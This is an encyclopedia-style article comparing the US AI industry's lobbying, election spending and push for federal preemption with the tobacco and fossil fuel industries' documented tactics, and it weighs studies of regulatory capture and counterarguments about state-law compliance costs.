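# AI industry political counter-mobilization compared with the tobacco and fossil fuel playbook

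## How tobacco and oil companies answered the campaigns against them

Counter-mobilization is organised political action by an industry and its allies against people who seek to restrict or discredit it. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and their investors have organised in this way in the United States since 2023. They have rapidly increased their spending on lobbying, paid for election campaigns and pushed for federal rules that would override state AI laws. Some of their allies dismiss people who warn of disaster as "doomers" or a "cult". The best-known group is Leading the Future, a network that favours light federal rules and started in August 2025 with money mainly from AI investors and OpenAI's president. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has put significant money behind a rival network, Public First, which campaigns for stronger safeguards.

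Critics of the first camp often accuse it of following the tobacco and fossil fuel playbook, the tactics attributed to those companies in court records, internal files and research. The companies used these tactics to fight both regulation and stigma. An industry is stigmatized when working for it, funding it or taking its money becomes disreputable. Whether the accusation holds depends on what the older industries did and what they were reacting to.

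### Tobacco: from the Plaza Hotel to Altria

Two surgeons linked smoking to lung cancer in 1939, and a 1950 article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* confirmed the link, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. By 1953 cigarette sales were falling, sick smokers were threatening to sue, and two studies of smoking and cancer had convinced executives that the industry's survival was at risk. That December the heads of all but one of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a joint response with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. (PBS's *A Council of War* dates the meeting to 15 December; Tobacco Tactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee* dates it to the 14th.) In a memo of 24 December, Hill & Knowlton called the cancer link "a serious problem of public relations".

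*Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States*, a 2010 Department of Justice brief to the Supreme Court, summarises a trial court's finding that the tobacco companies, normally rivals, agreed that none of them would present its cigarettes as less risky than the others'. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that, by PBS's count, ran in 448 newspapers. It said there was no proof that smoking causes lung cancer and promised that the companies would pay for research by highly regarded scientists. According to the brief, the companies held to this "open question" position for more than forty years.

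Tobacco companies funded research through the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. John Hill of Hill & Knowlton had persuaded their executives that supporting science would serve them better than avoiding it, since research they paid for could prolong a controversy. Company lawyers directed some of the work, and the companies cited the results without disclosing who had paid for them.

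Tobacco and oil companies took up a method that already existed. The sugar industry had set up its own research foundation in 1943, and according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*, the tobacco committee hired that foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (2026) repeats the usual view that tobacco companies wrote a playbook which others later adopted, while *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) credits sugar with inventing many of the methods. The latter claim may be too strong, but Hockett's move is at least a concrete case of know-how passing from one industry to another.

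The US Surgeon General's 1964 report on the health hazards of smoking led regulators to propose blunt health warnings. In 1965 Congress instead required a milder label on cigarette packs and barred the states from requiring their own wording. This was an early case of preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules on a subject. By then the companies spoke publicly through the Tobacco Institute. They paid more than $600 million for its work over four decades, according to the Department of Justice, and their chief executives sat on the committee that had the final say over its statements.

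Evidence that smoke harms bystanders then gave non-smokers their own complaint, and from the 1970s cities and states began to restrict smoking indoors. The companies answered with front groups, organisations that present themselves as independent while an industry funds or directs them. The Center for Indoor Air Research published influential papers on secondhand smoke without disclosing its connection to the tobacco industry. Indoor Air International described itself as a learned society, but Philip Morris and British American Tobacco funded it. The law firm Covington & Burling ran it and handled all the billing so that no payment could be traced directly to the companies. *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) quotes a 1989 Philip Morris paper on the secondhand-smoke fight: "we will need to speak as independent scientists, scientific groups and businessmen".

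The tobacco industry responded in other ways to the taxes and advertising limits proposed in the 1980s and 1990s. The Tobacco Institute set up a Labor Management Committee in 1983 as a buffer through which it could work with trade unions. Companies gave money to campaigns against domestic violence, partly to keep women's organisations neutral on smoking. They also offered voluntary codes. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a large UK-based tobacco company, which shows that companies knew such agreements did not work. They promoted them anyway to head off binding rules and gain credibility with governments.

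Lawsuits ended this phase. In 1994 someone leaked a few thousand secret industry documents to a tobacco control researcher, and that year states began suing to recover what they had spent on treating smokers. In 1998 the companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the attorneys general of 46 states, which released millions more documents (Smith and McDaniel 2016, *The Policy Dystopia Model*). The companies agreed to pay more than $200 billion over 25 years. In return the states dropped their claims, which limited the companies' liability, though individual smokers could still sue. The settlement also dissolved the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research.

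In 2003 the parent company, Philip Morris Companies, renamed itself Altria. It owned most of Kraft Foods at the time and said the new name better suited its broad business, but critics saw the change as an attempt to escape the stigma of tobacco. The change did not fully separate the company from its old name, which still appears beside the new one in the court docket in Justia's *USA v. Philip Morris USA Inc., et al* (2011).

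That docket comes from the fraud case the federal government brought against the cigarette manufacturers in 1999. After a nine-month trial with nearly 14,000 exhibits, a district judge ruled in 2006 that the companies had run a scheme to deceive the public for more than fifty years. In *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc.* (2009), the D.C. Circuit upheld the companies' liability but cut back some of the remedies. The companies disputed the law on appeal but did not challenge any finding of fact, so the tobacco history is better established than almost any other account of corporate influence.

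### Fossil fuels: from the Global Climate Coalition to the anti-boycott laws

The oil and coal industries' campaign also followed scientific warnings. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that warming had begun, and the United Nations set up its climate science panel. The next year oil, coal, car and other manufacturing interests formed the Global Climate Coalition, which disputed the science and warned of the cost of acting on it. The coalition ran its largest campaign against the treaty that became the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. That summer the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries, and the United States never ratified the protocol. Unlike the tobacco companies, the coalition's members split. BP, Shell and Ford had all left by the end of 1999, and the coalition closed in the early 2000s.

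Opponents of climate policy lobbied against bills in Congress, outspending environmental organisations and renewable energy firms by roughly ten to one. Total spending on climate lobbying there passed $2 billion between 2000 and 2016, about 4% of all lobbying expenditure, according to *Political Strategies to Overcome Climate Policy Obstructionism* (Srivastav and Rafaty, 2022). Opponents also offered politicians well-paid jobs after office, threatened to back the rivals of those who did not help, and funded institutions that promoted doubt about climate change. In Europe, carbon-intensive trade associations took a subtler approach, endorsing the EU's emissions trading scheme whenever it was up for reform in order to keep stricter regulation out.

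With the divestment campaign, the industry's opponents explicitly set out to stigmatize it. In 2011 students at Swarthmore College asked the college to sell its holdings in fossil fuel companies, and the following year the campaign group 350.org took the demand to campuses across the country. The campaigners aimed to damage oil companies' reputations, or what Srivastav and Rafaty call their "social license to operate", because selling shares to another investor takes no money from them. In 2015 journalists reported what Exxon's scientists had told the company about warming decades earlier, which led to the "Exxon Knew" campaign. States including New York and California sued. New York lost at trial in 2019, and no fossil fuel judgment yet has the reach of the tobacco ruling.

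ExxonMobil went to federal court in 2016 to stop investigations by the attorneys general of Massachusetts and New York. The pipeline company Energy Transfer sued the environmental group Greenpeace over protests against one of its pipelines, and a North Dakota jury found for the company in 2025. The Climate Leadership Council, a policy group, proposed to Congress that oil and gas companies accept a carbon price in exchange for immunity from suits over their past emissions. Its supporters argued that no climate law would pass without the oil majors' involvement. Many environmental groups were outraged, while others thought the emission cuts justified granting immunity.

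Advertising also continued in less visible forms. Kubinec and Mahajan (2025), in *Fifty Shades of Greenwashing*, scored climate advertisements on Facebook and Instagram for misleading content meant to prevent regulation. Much of this content came from organisations with undisclosed links to the fossil fuel industry. The advertisers targeted left-leaning communities near fossil fuel assets and made comparatively little effort to change national opinion. The study is observational, so it does not prove what caused this pattern.

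The newest response dates from 2021, when banks, insurers and fund managers had begun to limit their dealings with coal and oil. Texas passed a law that keeps state funds and contracts away from financial firms that boycott energy companies. West Virginia, Kentucky and Oklahoma adopted similar laws in 2022. Such laws use the state to penalise firms that stigmatise an industry by refusing to deal with it. Tobacco companies had no such protection when universities and pension funds sold tobacco shares in the 1990s.

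### How researchers classify the tactics

Most attempts to classify this history start from the tobacco archive, which held more than 14 million documents by 2016. Ulucanlar and colleagues took 65 published papers on how the companies had fought taxes and marketing rules, and coded every argument and action they found. They named the result the policy dystopia model because the companies' arguments together predict that the proposed policy will fail and damage the whole of society.

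The companies exaggerate the harm a policy would do, claiming that it will destroy jobs, encourage smuggling, break trade law or create a "nanny state". They also play down its benefits, usually by claiming that the evidence is too weak or that voluntary measures already work. They match each argument to a suitable speaker, such as an economist for job losses or a police officer for smuggling, so that a company's private loss comes across as a public concern.

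The model has three main strategies for action (building coalitions, managing information and taking a direct part in policy-making) and two lesser ones, litigation and illicit trade. These strategies reinforce one another. For example, R.J. Reynolds created both an anti-smuggling front group and a subsidiary that maintained its smuggling networks in Canada, and the industry then used the smuggling problem to get a tax rise reversed.

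The companies preferred to defeat a proposal. If they couldn't, they tried to delay or weaken it, block future laws, overturn it once it passed, or get around it. *Looking back and planning ahead* (2025) applied this model to New Zealand, where the government repealed a set of measures meant to end smoking. The model's developers acknowledge its limits. Many of the papers it draws on cover old events, some from the 1970s, and most concern rich countries.

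Ulucanlar, Lauber and colleagues (2023), in *Corporate Political Activity*, compared tobacco with alcohol, ultra-processed food and gambling, and found that all four industries used similar methods. They grouped the actions into six strategies: gaining access to policy-makers, using the law, manufacturing public support, shaping evidence, displacing public health measures with weaker ones, and managing reputations. They add that fossil fuel companies draw on the same playbook. The alcohol industry did not fully fit this pattern when it faced road safety policy. It made no dystopian predictions and backed education campaigns that would barely affect its sales.

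The best-known classification for fossil fuels covers only arguments. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) identifies twelve arguments for doing little about climate change while accepting that it exists. It groups each argument by the question about climate action that its proponents answer with "no".

| Question | Arguments for delay |
|---|---|
| Is it our responsibility? | Individual consumers should change; other countries emit more; others will take advantage if we act |
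| Do we need transformative change? | Technology will solve it; fossil fuels are part of the solution; our targets are already ambitious; incentives only, no restrictions |
| Is action worth the cost? | It hurts the poor; it threatens living standards; no policy should go ahead until everyone accepts it |
| Is it still possible? | Society cannot change that much; it is too late |

The paper gives BP's "Know your carbon footprint" campaign as an example of shifting responsibility to consumers. Its co-authors drew up the list of arguments from their expertise, then refined it against written testimony to the Massachusetts legislature and news coverage from several countries. The list does not measure how often anyone uses the arguments or whether they work.

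### Ten tactics and three grades

These schemes overlap, and they are too detailed to apply to a new industry category by category. The ten tactics in the table cover most of the same material. Nine appear under other names in the 2023 scheme. The tenth, limits on liability, comes from the histories of the 1998 settlement and the Climate Leadership Council's offer. Ulucanlar and colleagues collected several of the tobacco examples in the right-hand column.

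| Tactic | What it consists of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disputing or hiding harm | Denying a harm, playing it down, or withholding evidence of it | The "open question" line on lung cancer |
| Funding research | Paying for studies in order to get useful findings or prolong doubt | The Council for Tobacco Research |
| Front groups | Working through bodies that conceal who funds or directs them | Indoor Air International |
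| Lobbying | Pressing legislators and officials directly | Two tobacco firms hired the chief US negotiator of a trade treaty to argue against plain packs in Canada |
| Election money | Paying to help or defeat candidates and parties | Tobacco contributions to political campaigns |
| Preemption | Getting a higher level of government to bar rules at a lower one | State laws that stopped US localities passing strong tobacco rules |
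| Discrediting critics | Attacking opponents' motives, competence or character | Philip Morris's 1990–92 plan to "isolate and contest" key individuals |
| Legal pressure on critics | Suing or threatening researchers, campaigners or investigators | Court injunctions sought against unwelcome studies |
| Limits on liability | Seeking laws or settlements that cap or bar claims for damage | Proposed immunity for past emissions |
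| Image repair through voluntary standards | Offering self-regulation to restore trust and forestall binding rules | A 1994 advertising code in Uzbekistan that replaced a planned law |

Anti-boycott laws are a later addition to the list, since only the fossil fuel history has them.

AI investors now spend on elections through super PACs, which exist because of court decisions in 2010, long after the tobacco settlement. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It must name its donors, unlike a dark money group, which is a nonprofit that spends on politics without naming them. Because the sums spent through super PACs have no exact counterpart in the tobacco record, the fair comparison is between the purposes of the spending.

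A tactic counts as present when documents or on-the-record statements show that a named company, its executives or investors, or a group they fund did everything the definition requires. The documents can be spending disclosures, court records, contracts or internal papers. If the definition includes a purpose, such as funding research to prolong doubt, the evidence must also show that purpose. The tactic does not have to succeed, so a failed lobbying campaign still counts. The grade applies only to those who acted, not to their competitors.

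A tactic is graded partial when the act is on record but part of the definition is unmet or rests on inference. The Global Climate Coalition would get this grade as a front group because its bland name obscured its industry backing, but its membership was widely known in Washington. A tactic is graded absent when the public record contains no documented case of it.

"Absent" is the weakest grade because it can change suddenly. Anyone grading the tobacco companies from public sources in 1990 would have missed much of what the leak and the settlement later revealed. No comparable archive exists for AI companies, most of which are young and have faced few trials, so a clean record in 2026 is weaker evidence than one after forty years of litigation would be.

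### Motive and harm

Some of the tactics on this list are common to business in general. *How Does the Tobacco Industry Attempt to Influence Marketing Regulations?* (2014) based its tobacco categories on a 1999 scheme by the management scholars Hillman and Hitt, who described how any corporation deals with government by supplying information, offering financial incentives and building constituencies. A company with an honest objection to a badly drafted bill would do all of that. Finding that AI companies lobby and give to candidates is therefore weak evidence that they are acting in bad faith. Hidden funding would be much stronger evidence, because a company with a good case has less reason to hide its involvement.

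Ulucanlar and colleagues point out that companies in different industries may behave alike partly because they hire the same public relations firms and share board members. Their classifications also lean against companies by design. The 2016 team explicitly rejected the assumption that companies deal honestly with governments. That was a reasonable starting point for tobacco, given the archive, but using it for another industry presumes dishonesty that still has to be proven. Their tables list "This law will cost jobs" as an industry argument, though sometimes a law does cost jobs.

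The climate literature is more careful about motive. Lamb and colleagues write that arguments for delay often contain partial truths and that people may make them in good faith. One of their examples comes from Yale University, not an oil company. *Well-meaning discourses of climate delay* (Stern, 2020) goes further, identifying arguments by supporters of climate action that can also delay it, such as insisting on nothing less than transformational change.

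American courts use a different test from the classifications. The Constitution protects attempts to persuade the government, even selfish ones, but the tobacco companies lost that protection because their executives knew their statements were false. The appeal judges, as the Department of Justice quotes them, were "not dealing with accidental falsehoods, or sincere attempts to persuade". A list of tactics cannot by itself show whether a company knows its public statements are false.

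Similar political tactics do not show that two industries' products are equally harmful. Tobacco was killing about 6 million people a year when Ulucanlar and colleagues published their model. Gambling companies use many of the same methods, but this is not evidence that betting is as deadly as smoking. Likewise, the harm AI does or might do has to be assessed from evidence about AI systems, not from the political tactics of the companies that sell them.

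## The view that AI companies are following the same course

Most people who accuse AI companies of repeating the tobacco and oil companies' conduct are academics who study the harms of technology or campaigners against corporate money in politics. Jones and Sunderland (2025), of the American political reform group Issue One, make the accusation most plainly in *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics*. They argue that the older industries all worked to "deny harm, distort evidence, and delay oversight", and that technology companies now use the same tactics, "but on a larger, faster, and more insidious scale".

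People who hold this view also cite Tim Kendall, once Facebook's director of monetization, who told a House committee in 2020, "We took a page from Big Tobacco's playbook." But Kendall was describing how Facebook made its product addictive, not how it dealt with Congress.

Most of Jones and Sunderland's other evidence also concerns social media and search. It is relevant to AI mainly because Google and Meta are now large AI developers with years of political experience. Google made 22 grants to European news outlets at the start of 2015, the year in which the European Commission brought antitrust charges against it. The number had risen to 276 by 2016, and it fell steeply once the disputes were over. The closest AI example is a fellowship programme for policy staff at the American Association for the Advancement of Science. A former Microsoft executive reportedly conceived it, and a handful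 of technology companies provide about 35% of its funding. Jones and Sunderland compare such programmes to the drug industry's "revolving door", in which officials and company staff trade places, except that these programmes don't require companies to wait for anyone to change jobs.

### Twenty-seven mechanisms in five categories

Birhane, Angius and colleagues make the most systematic case for this view in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a paper from a June 2026 conference on fairness and accountability in computing. They looked for signs of regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. By "Big AI" they mean newer developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, together with Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia. They write that many of these companies' methods "mirror strategies" that tobacco, drug and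 oil companies used earlier. They call the industry's influence "so corrosive that policymakers ought to treat it as an emergency".

Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news reports about AI regulation. They drew up a list of mechanisms from their meeting notes and earlier writing on capture, including work on tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals. They tried the list on 25 articles, revised it, applied it to another 75 and revised it again. The final version has 27 mechanisms.

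| Category | Number of mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying; political contributions; threatening a government with economic loss |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | The revolving door; officials who own shares in companies they oversee |
| Market influence | 4 | Getting small firms to oppose a rule; setting standards through a friendly consortium |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Disregarding or misinterpreting existing laws; retaliating against whistleblowers |
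| Epistemic and discourse influence (shaping knowledge and public debate) | 10 | Funding research; playing down risks; complaining of unfair rules; officials repeating industry arguments |

The team drew the 25 validation articles at random from 100 that experts had collected. Another 75 articles came from Reuters, which the team chose for its high reliability ratings. To find them, the team searched Google News for three periods: October 2023 to February 2024, covering the first global AI summit, in Britain, and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act; April to June 2024, covering the South Korean summit; and January to March 2025, covering the Paris summit. The search returned more than 24,000 results. The team kept only Reuters articles with certain words in their titles, such as "openai", "regulat*" and "antitrust", which left 683. It picked 181 of these by hand as relevant and credible,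 then sampled the 75.

Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances of the mechanisms, 79 in the validation set and 170 in the Reuters set. All of the validation articles and 64 of the 75 Reuters articles contained at least one. The most common category was epistemic and discourse influence, followed by elusion of law. The average rose from about two mechanisms per article in the first two periods to about three in early 2025. They also report that epistemic and discourse influence grew substantially over time, which they take as a sign that the way people frame AI is becoming more important.

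Nearly half of the articles (49) also contained an argument that the team read as an attempt to justify capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15. Appeals to the national interest, including warnings about losing the "AI race", came next, followed by appeals to competitiveness. These arguments resemble the tobacco arguments that Ulucanlar and colleagues collected.

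Some of the paper's most direct evidence comes from outside the coded articles. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, obtained documents on the drafting of EU technology rules and says they show that technology companies used direct pressure, covert groups and experts they had funded to reduce safety obligations and win exemptions for key AI products. Birhane and colleagues also point to the code of practice for general-purpose AI that accompanies the AI Act. Companies helped draft it, and its human rights protections grew weaker with each draft until they became optional. If these accounts are right, the companies got some of what they wanted.

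### How an article becomes an instance

Two members of the team read each article separately and filled in a form with the category, the mechanism, the passage that supported it and any argument used to justify it. Then they compared forms and settled on a final set of labels.

One of the articles, from the European startup news site Sifted, described a partnership between the French AI developer Mistral and the German defence startup Helsing as Mistral's attempt to build stronger ties with the German government. One coder, but not the other, labelled this "economic coercion of government", which the team defines as using a possible economic gain or loss as a threat to change a government's decisions. The team decided that only explicit threats should count and dropped the label because Mistral had made none.

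Coders also record justifying arguments on the form. Sraders, reporting on the partnership for Sifted, quoted Helsing's co-founder Gundbert Scherf as saying, "Europe needs to demonstrate its strength as a global player". Here the statement supports a business deal and does not oppose any rule, though it resembles the national interest argument. The coders caught the mistake over coercion when they discussed it, but they had nearly recorded a company looking for government customers as a company threatening a government.

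The coders did keep a label for an article about a "consent or pay" scheme, under which users either agree to have their personal data processed or pay a fee. They filed it under "misinterpret laws" because they decided that the company had misread privacy law to appear compliant, rather than ignoring it altogether. An instance can therefore be a judgement about a disputed legal question, made from a news report.

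### Weaknesses in the count

Before any discussion, the two coders chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, shared at least one on another 44, and shared none on the remaining 35. Two people choosing several mechanisms from a list of 27 will seldom match exactly, so the low number of exact matches is less concerning than the 35 articles on which the coders had nothing in common despite working with the same definitions. Discussion corrected simple slips, and the team left out any mechanism on which the pair could not agree. But agreement between two colleagues after a discussion does not show that outsiders would reach the same answer.

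The validation articles also inflate the total. Researchers had shared them in a private forum because they concerned regulation and industry narratives and, as expected, every one contained a mechanism. Lobbying appeared in 40% of them but in only 3% of the Reuters articles, or about two out of 75. The revolving door appeared in 24% of the validation articles and 5% of the Reuters articles. The Reuters figures are the better guide, though the team chose those articles for relevance too. Reuters may also write little about lobbying during summits, and neither set measures how much lobbying took place.

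Much of the count has little to do with political organising. Disregarding existing laws (17%) and misinterpreting them (14%) were among the most frequent mechanisms, and they cover antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour disputes. The team used "antitrust" as one of the words to filter titles, which may have raised the number. A developer that infringes copyright to train a model has not thereby mobilised against its critics. There is still a reasonable argument for including lawbreaking, since a company can ignore a rule until governments give up and legalise what it does, as Uber did with taxi regulation. The count also includes mechanisms that are not acts by companies. For example, the coders record "government adopting industry framing" when an official repeats an industry argument, whether or not any company asked for it.

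The study also cannot show that AI companies behave more like tobacco companies than like other businesses. The team based the list partly on research on tobacco, oil and pharmaceuticals, so some resemblance was there from the start. They did not code news about airlines or supermarkets for comparison, though firms in those industries also lobby and complain about red tape. But the list has no entry for preemption or limits on liability, two of the more distinctive features of the older industries' history.

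Birhane and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They write that the study "does not seek to quantify the extent to which capture occurs" and that it cannot connect the mechanisms to regulatory outcomes. They also warn of bias in their sample and of possible changes in how Reuters reports. The University of Edinburgh's publicity for the study, *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, is less cautious. It opens with the claim that AI companies use "similar techniques to Big Tobacco, Big Pharma and Big Oil", and only near the end quotes a researcher who says the team cannot draw a causal link between attempts at capture and citizens' loss of power. The study is best used as a checklist of methods to look for, because the number 249 depends too heavily on which articles the team chose and how they read them to measure anything about the industry.

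### Influence without capture

An earlier study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), defines capture more strictly, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence. A law that companies lobbied for does not qualify if it serves the public interest. The study also describes some industry involvement as desirable, because officials need companies' technical knowledge. Under this definition of capture, most of the 249 instances show at best that industry influence produced a policy outcome, not that the outcome went against the public interest.

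Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, think tank experts and others, a few of them in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of possible mechanisms and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

| Mechanism | Interviews (of 17) | What companies do |
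|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions officials consider |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby, hold private meetings, host dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shape research through money and computing resources |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold information or release it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Use their executives' prestige and reputation for expertise |
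| Media capture | 7 | Influence coverage that in turn influences officials |

The two studies support each other on some points. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies telling officials that the United States must avoid regulation to win an arms race with China, which matches the national interest argument in the Reuters articles. Both papers also discuss Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who joined Mistral. The interviewees said he then lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements.

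Wei and colleagues also report that many companies that supported AI regulation in public were much less supportive in private. This resembles the tobacco industry's record more than lobbying alone does, because it involves telling voters one thing and officials another. But the interviews were anonymous, so it is hard to check which companies did this or how often.

However, most interviewees did not think companies had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. Some thought particular companies sincerely wanted to protect the public, while others suspected large firms of backing rules they already met in order to burden competitors. One interviewee warned against treating the industry as a single body. Some compared AI with industries other than tobacco. One likened its revolving door to that of the early nuclear power industry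 in the 1950s, and another expected it to reach the scale of the defence sector's.

The two papers disagree partly about what the public interest requires. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation, from preventing harm to promoting innovation and competitiveness. Someone who ranks innovation highly could accept "regulation stifles innovation" as a relevant objection, but Birhane and colleagues record it as a narrative that rationalises capture. Wei and colleagues leave the question open and caution that accusations of capture during a live debate can be premature or counterproductive.

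However, their interviews are now old. When they took place, no government in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing rules for general-purpose AI. Only four interviewees considered donations and gifts an important mechanism, though another expected them to become one. One interviewee pointed to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz's 2023 announcement that it would back candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not.

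### The cryptocurrency model

That prediction came true within two years. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (September 2026) reports that AI companies and a few of their leaders and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. The donors include OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Campaign Legal Center, which wants tighter rules on election money, says AI companies and their leaders first gave heavily to Donald Trump's inauguration, then gained influence over the new administration's policy, and then turned to Congress.

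The centre complains that a very small group can drown out everyone else just as governments decide how to regulate AI. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70% of Americans opposed building AI data centres in their area. It proposes fuller disclosure of donors and stricter enforcement of the rule that outside groups must act independently of candidates. Ultimately, it wants to overturn the legal framework that allows unlimited spending.

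Campaign Legal Center names oil and pharmaceutical companies as predecessors because they have spent heavily on elections and lobbying for decades. But it says the AI donors are "closely tracking" a much more recent model, the cryptocurrency industry. According to the consumer group Public Citizen, crypto companies put more than $170 million into congressional races in 2024, over a third of all corporate election money in that cycle. The AI total is of similar size, though the two are not strictly comparable because the AI figure includes gifts from individuals.

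Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight* traces the AI campaign's tactics and staff to the crypto campaign, with especially close ties to the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory. Shared staff, like Robert Hockett's move from sugar to tobacco, are stronger evidence of borrowing than similar tactics alone. But the known borrowing is from crypto to AI, and it involves a way of spending money on elections rather than a way of disputing science.

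The $180 million also doesn't measure the size of a campaign against regulation, because it includes money from Anthropic, which backs Public First. Campaign Legal Center objects to the political power of a few rich donors, whatever they want, so its objection covers both sides. Anyone who accuses those donors of following the tobacco companies is also claiming that they are spending to escape rules and that they know of harms they are hiding or denying.

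## The view that this is ordinary politics

Leading the Future's launch press release, published by Georgia CEO as *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), names Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and several others as backers, and gives the initial funding as more than $100 million. According to the release, the network plans to elect candidates who favour AI development and oppose those who would constrain it. Two professional strategists run the network: Zac Moffatt, who founded the Republican firm Targeted Victory, and Josh Vlasto, a former press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer.

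People who reject the tobacco comparison see the AI industry's political campaign as normal behavior for an American interest group. Moffatt, Vlasto and their allies argue mostly about AI policy and say little about tobacco, but four of their arguments are relevant to the comparison.

### Conflicting state laws hurt small developers most

Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, makes this argument most fully. In *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, Perault (2025) writes that a large platform may have hundreds of lawyers and can spare engineers to adapt its product to each state. Some startups have no full-time lawyer and would have to take engineers off building the product. He concludes that a patchwork of state laws is a nuisance to large companies but could "cripple Little Tech", the firm's name for startups. Perault wants Congress to regulate how companies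 design and build models, while states continue to enforce their consumer protection, civil rights and criminal laws.

White House adviser David Sacks used the same argument in December 2025 to defend President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. He complained of "fifty different states running in fifty different directions" (Insurance Journal, 2025) and said this would be hard on small companies. Writing for the free-market Cato Institute, Londono (2026) accepts in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework could help both consumers and industry, provided it overrides state rules.

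Andreessen Horowitz invests in startups, so it has a financial interest in this argument, but some who agree with it do not. Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, signed the first broad state AI law in 2024 and later asked Congress to override such laws, as Adam Thierer told a House committee (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). Virginia's Republican governor vetoed a similar bill in 2025, citing the burden on small firms. *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid* (Arnold and Amdur, 2026) also calls for Congress to act instead of the states, but on national security grounds and with decisive controls.

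Supporters have also tried to quantify the burden of regulation. The Common Sense Institute (2025), a research group whose report names no funder, estimated that the Colorado law would leave the state with about 40,000 fewer jobs and nearly $7 billion less economic output in 2030. The law would have required employers, lenders and others who use AI in important decisions to check their systems for discrimination every year, tell people when AI was involved and let them appeal.

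But the institute's economic model assumed that the law would raise production costs by 1% in six sectors, including finance and healthcare; the institute did not measure the cost of compliance. It calls 1% conservative, but says it chose the number partly because there was little data. Its separate estimates for AI developers vary widely with the assumptions. If the law only slowed the growth of venture capital by 17%, Colorado would have 328 fewer jobs in 2030. If it cut the growth of the whole technology sector by about 40%, the loss would be 30,359. The institute took both percentages from research on venture capital in Europe after the EU's privacy law. It mostly left out any benefit to the people the Colorado law was meant to protect.

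Crenshaw and Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, extended the Colorado analysis to the whole country and estimated losses of between 92,000 and 713,000 jobs. The higher figure rests on a 1% drop in productivity that the James Madison Institute, a free-market group in Florida, had assumed in order to estimate a $38 billion loss in that state. The Common Sense Institute calculated what the same drop would do to Colorado, but Crenshaw and Richards wrongly say that it "projects a 1% decline in productivity".

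Nobody will be able to check the Colorado figures, because the law never took effect. In May 2026, weeks before it was due to start, the state replaced it with a lighter one that centres on disclosure, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). The replacement supports the complaint that the original was badly designed, but it also shows that a state can correct its own mistake without Congress.

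Fortune's opinion article *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026) cites one company, the self-driving startup PerceptIn, which it says budgeted $10,000 to comply with American AI regulations, paid more than $344,000 per project and went out of business. The figures appeared earlier in Kennedy School Review's *Why Compliance Costs of AI Commercialization May Be Holding Start-Ups Back*, an account by people with first-hand experience of the company. The costs it itemises arose in China, Japan and an unnamed European city. The $10,000 was the budget for the European pilot, where officials wanted a plan for 40 risk scenarios and the work eventually took 400 working days and $200,000. PerceptIn's experience shows how unfamiliar rules can hurt a small firm, but none of the itemised costs came from an American state's AI law.

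California offers better evidence because the state had to publish an estimate of what its new privacy rules would cost. Rinehart (2025) discusses the estimate in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, an analysis for the free-market American Enterprise Institute. Economists working for the state put the first-year cost of a risk assessment at $6,768 per business, and the cost of the rules on automated decisions at $21,874 to $32,810. These sums would be negligible for large companies but might matter to a startup.

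Rinehart's own totals are less reliable because they appear to contain an arithmetic error. Rinehart uses the official inputs to estimate that the two requirements would cost $22 billion to $35 billion over ten years, but the official annual figures add up to only about $2.4 billion to $3.9 billion over that period, even before discounting. Rinehart does warn that compliance estimates are "notoriously unreliable" and says the costs might still be justified.

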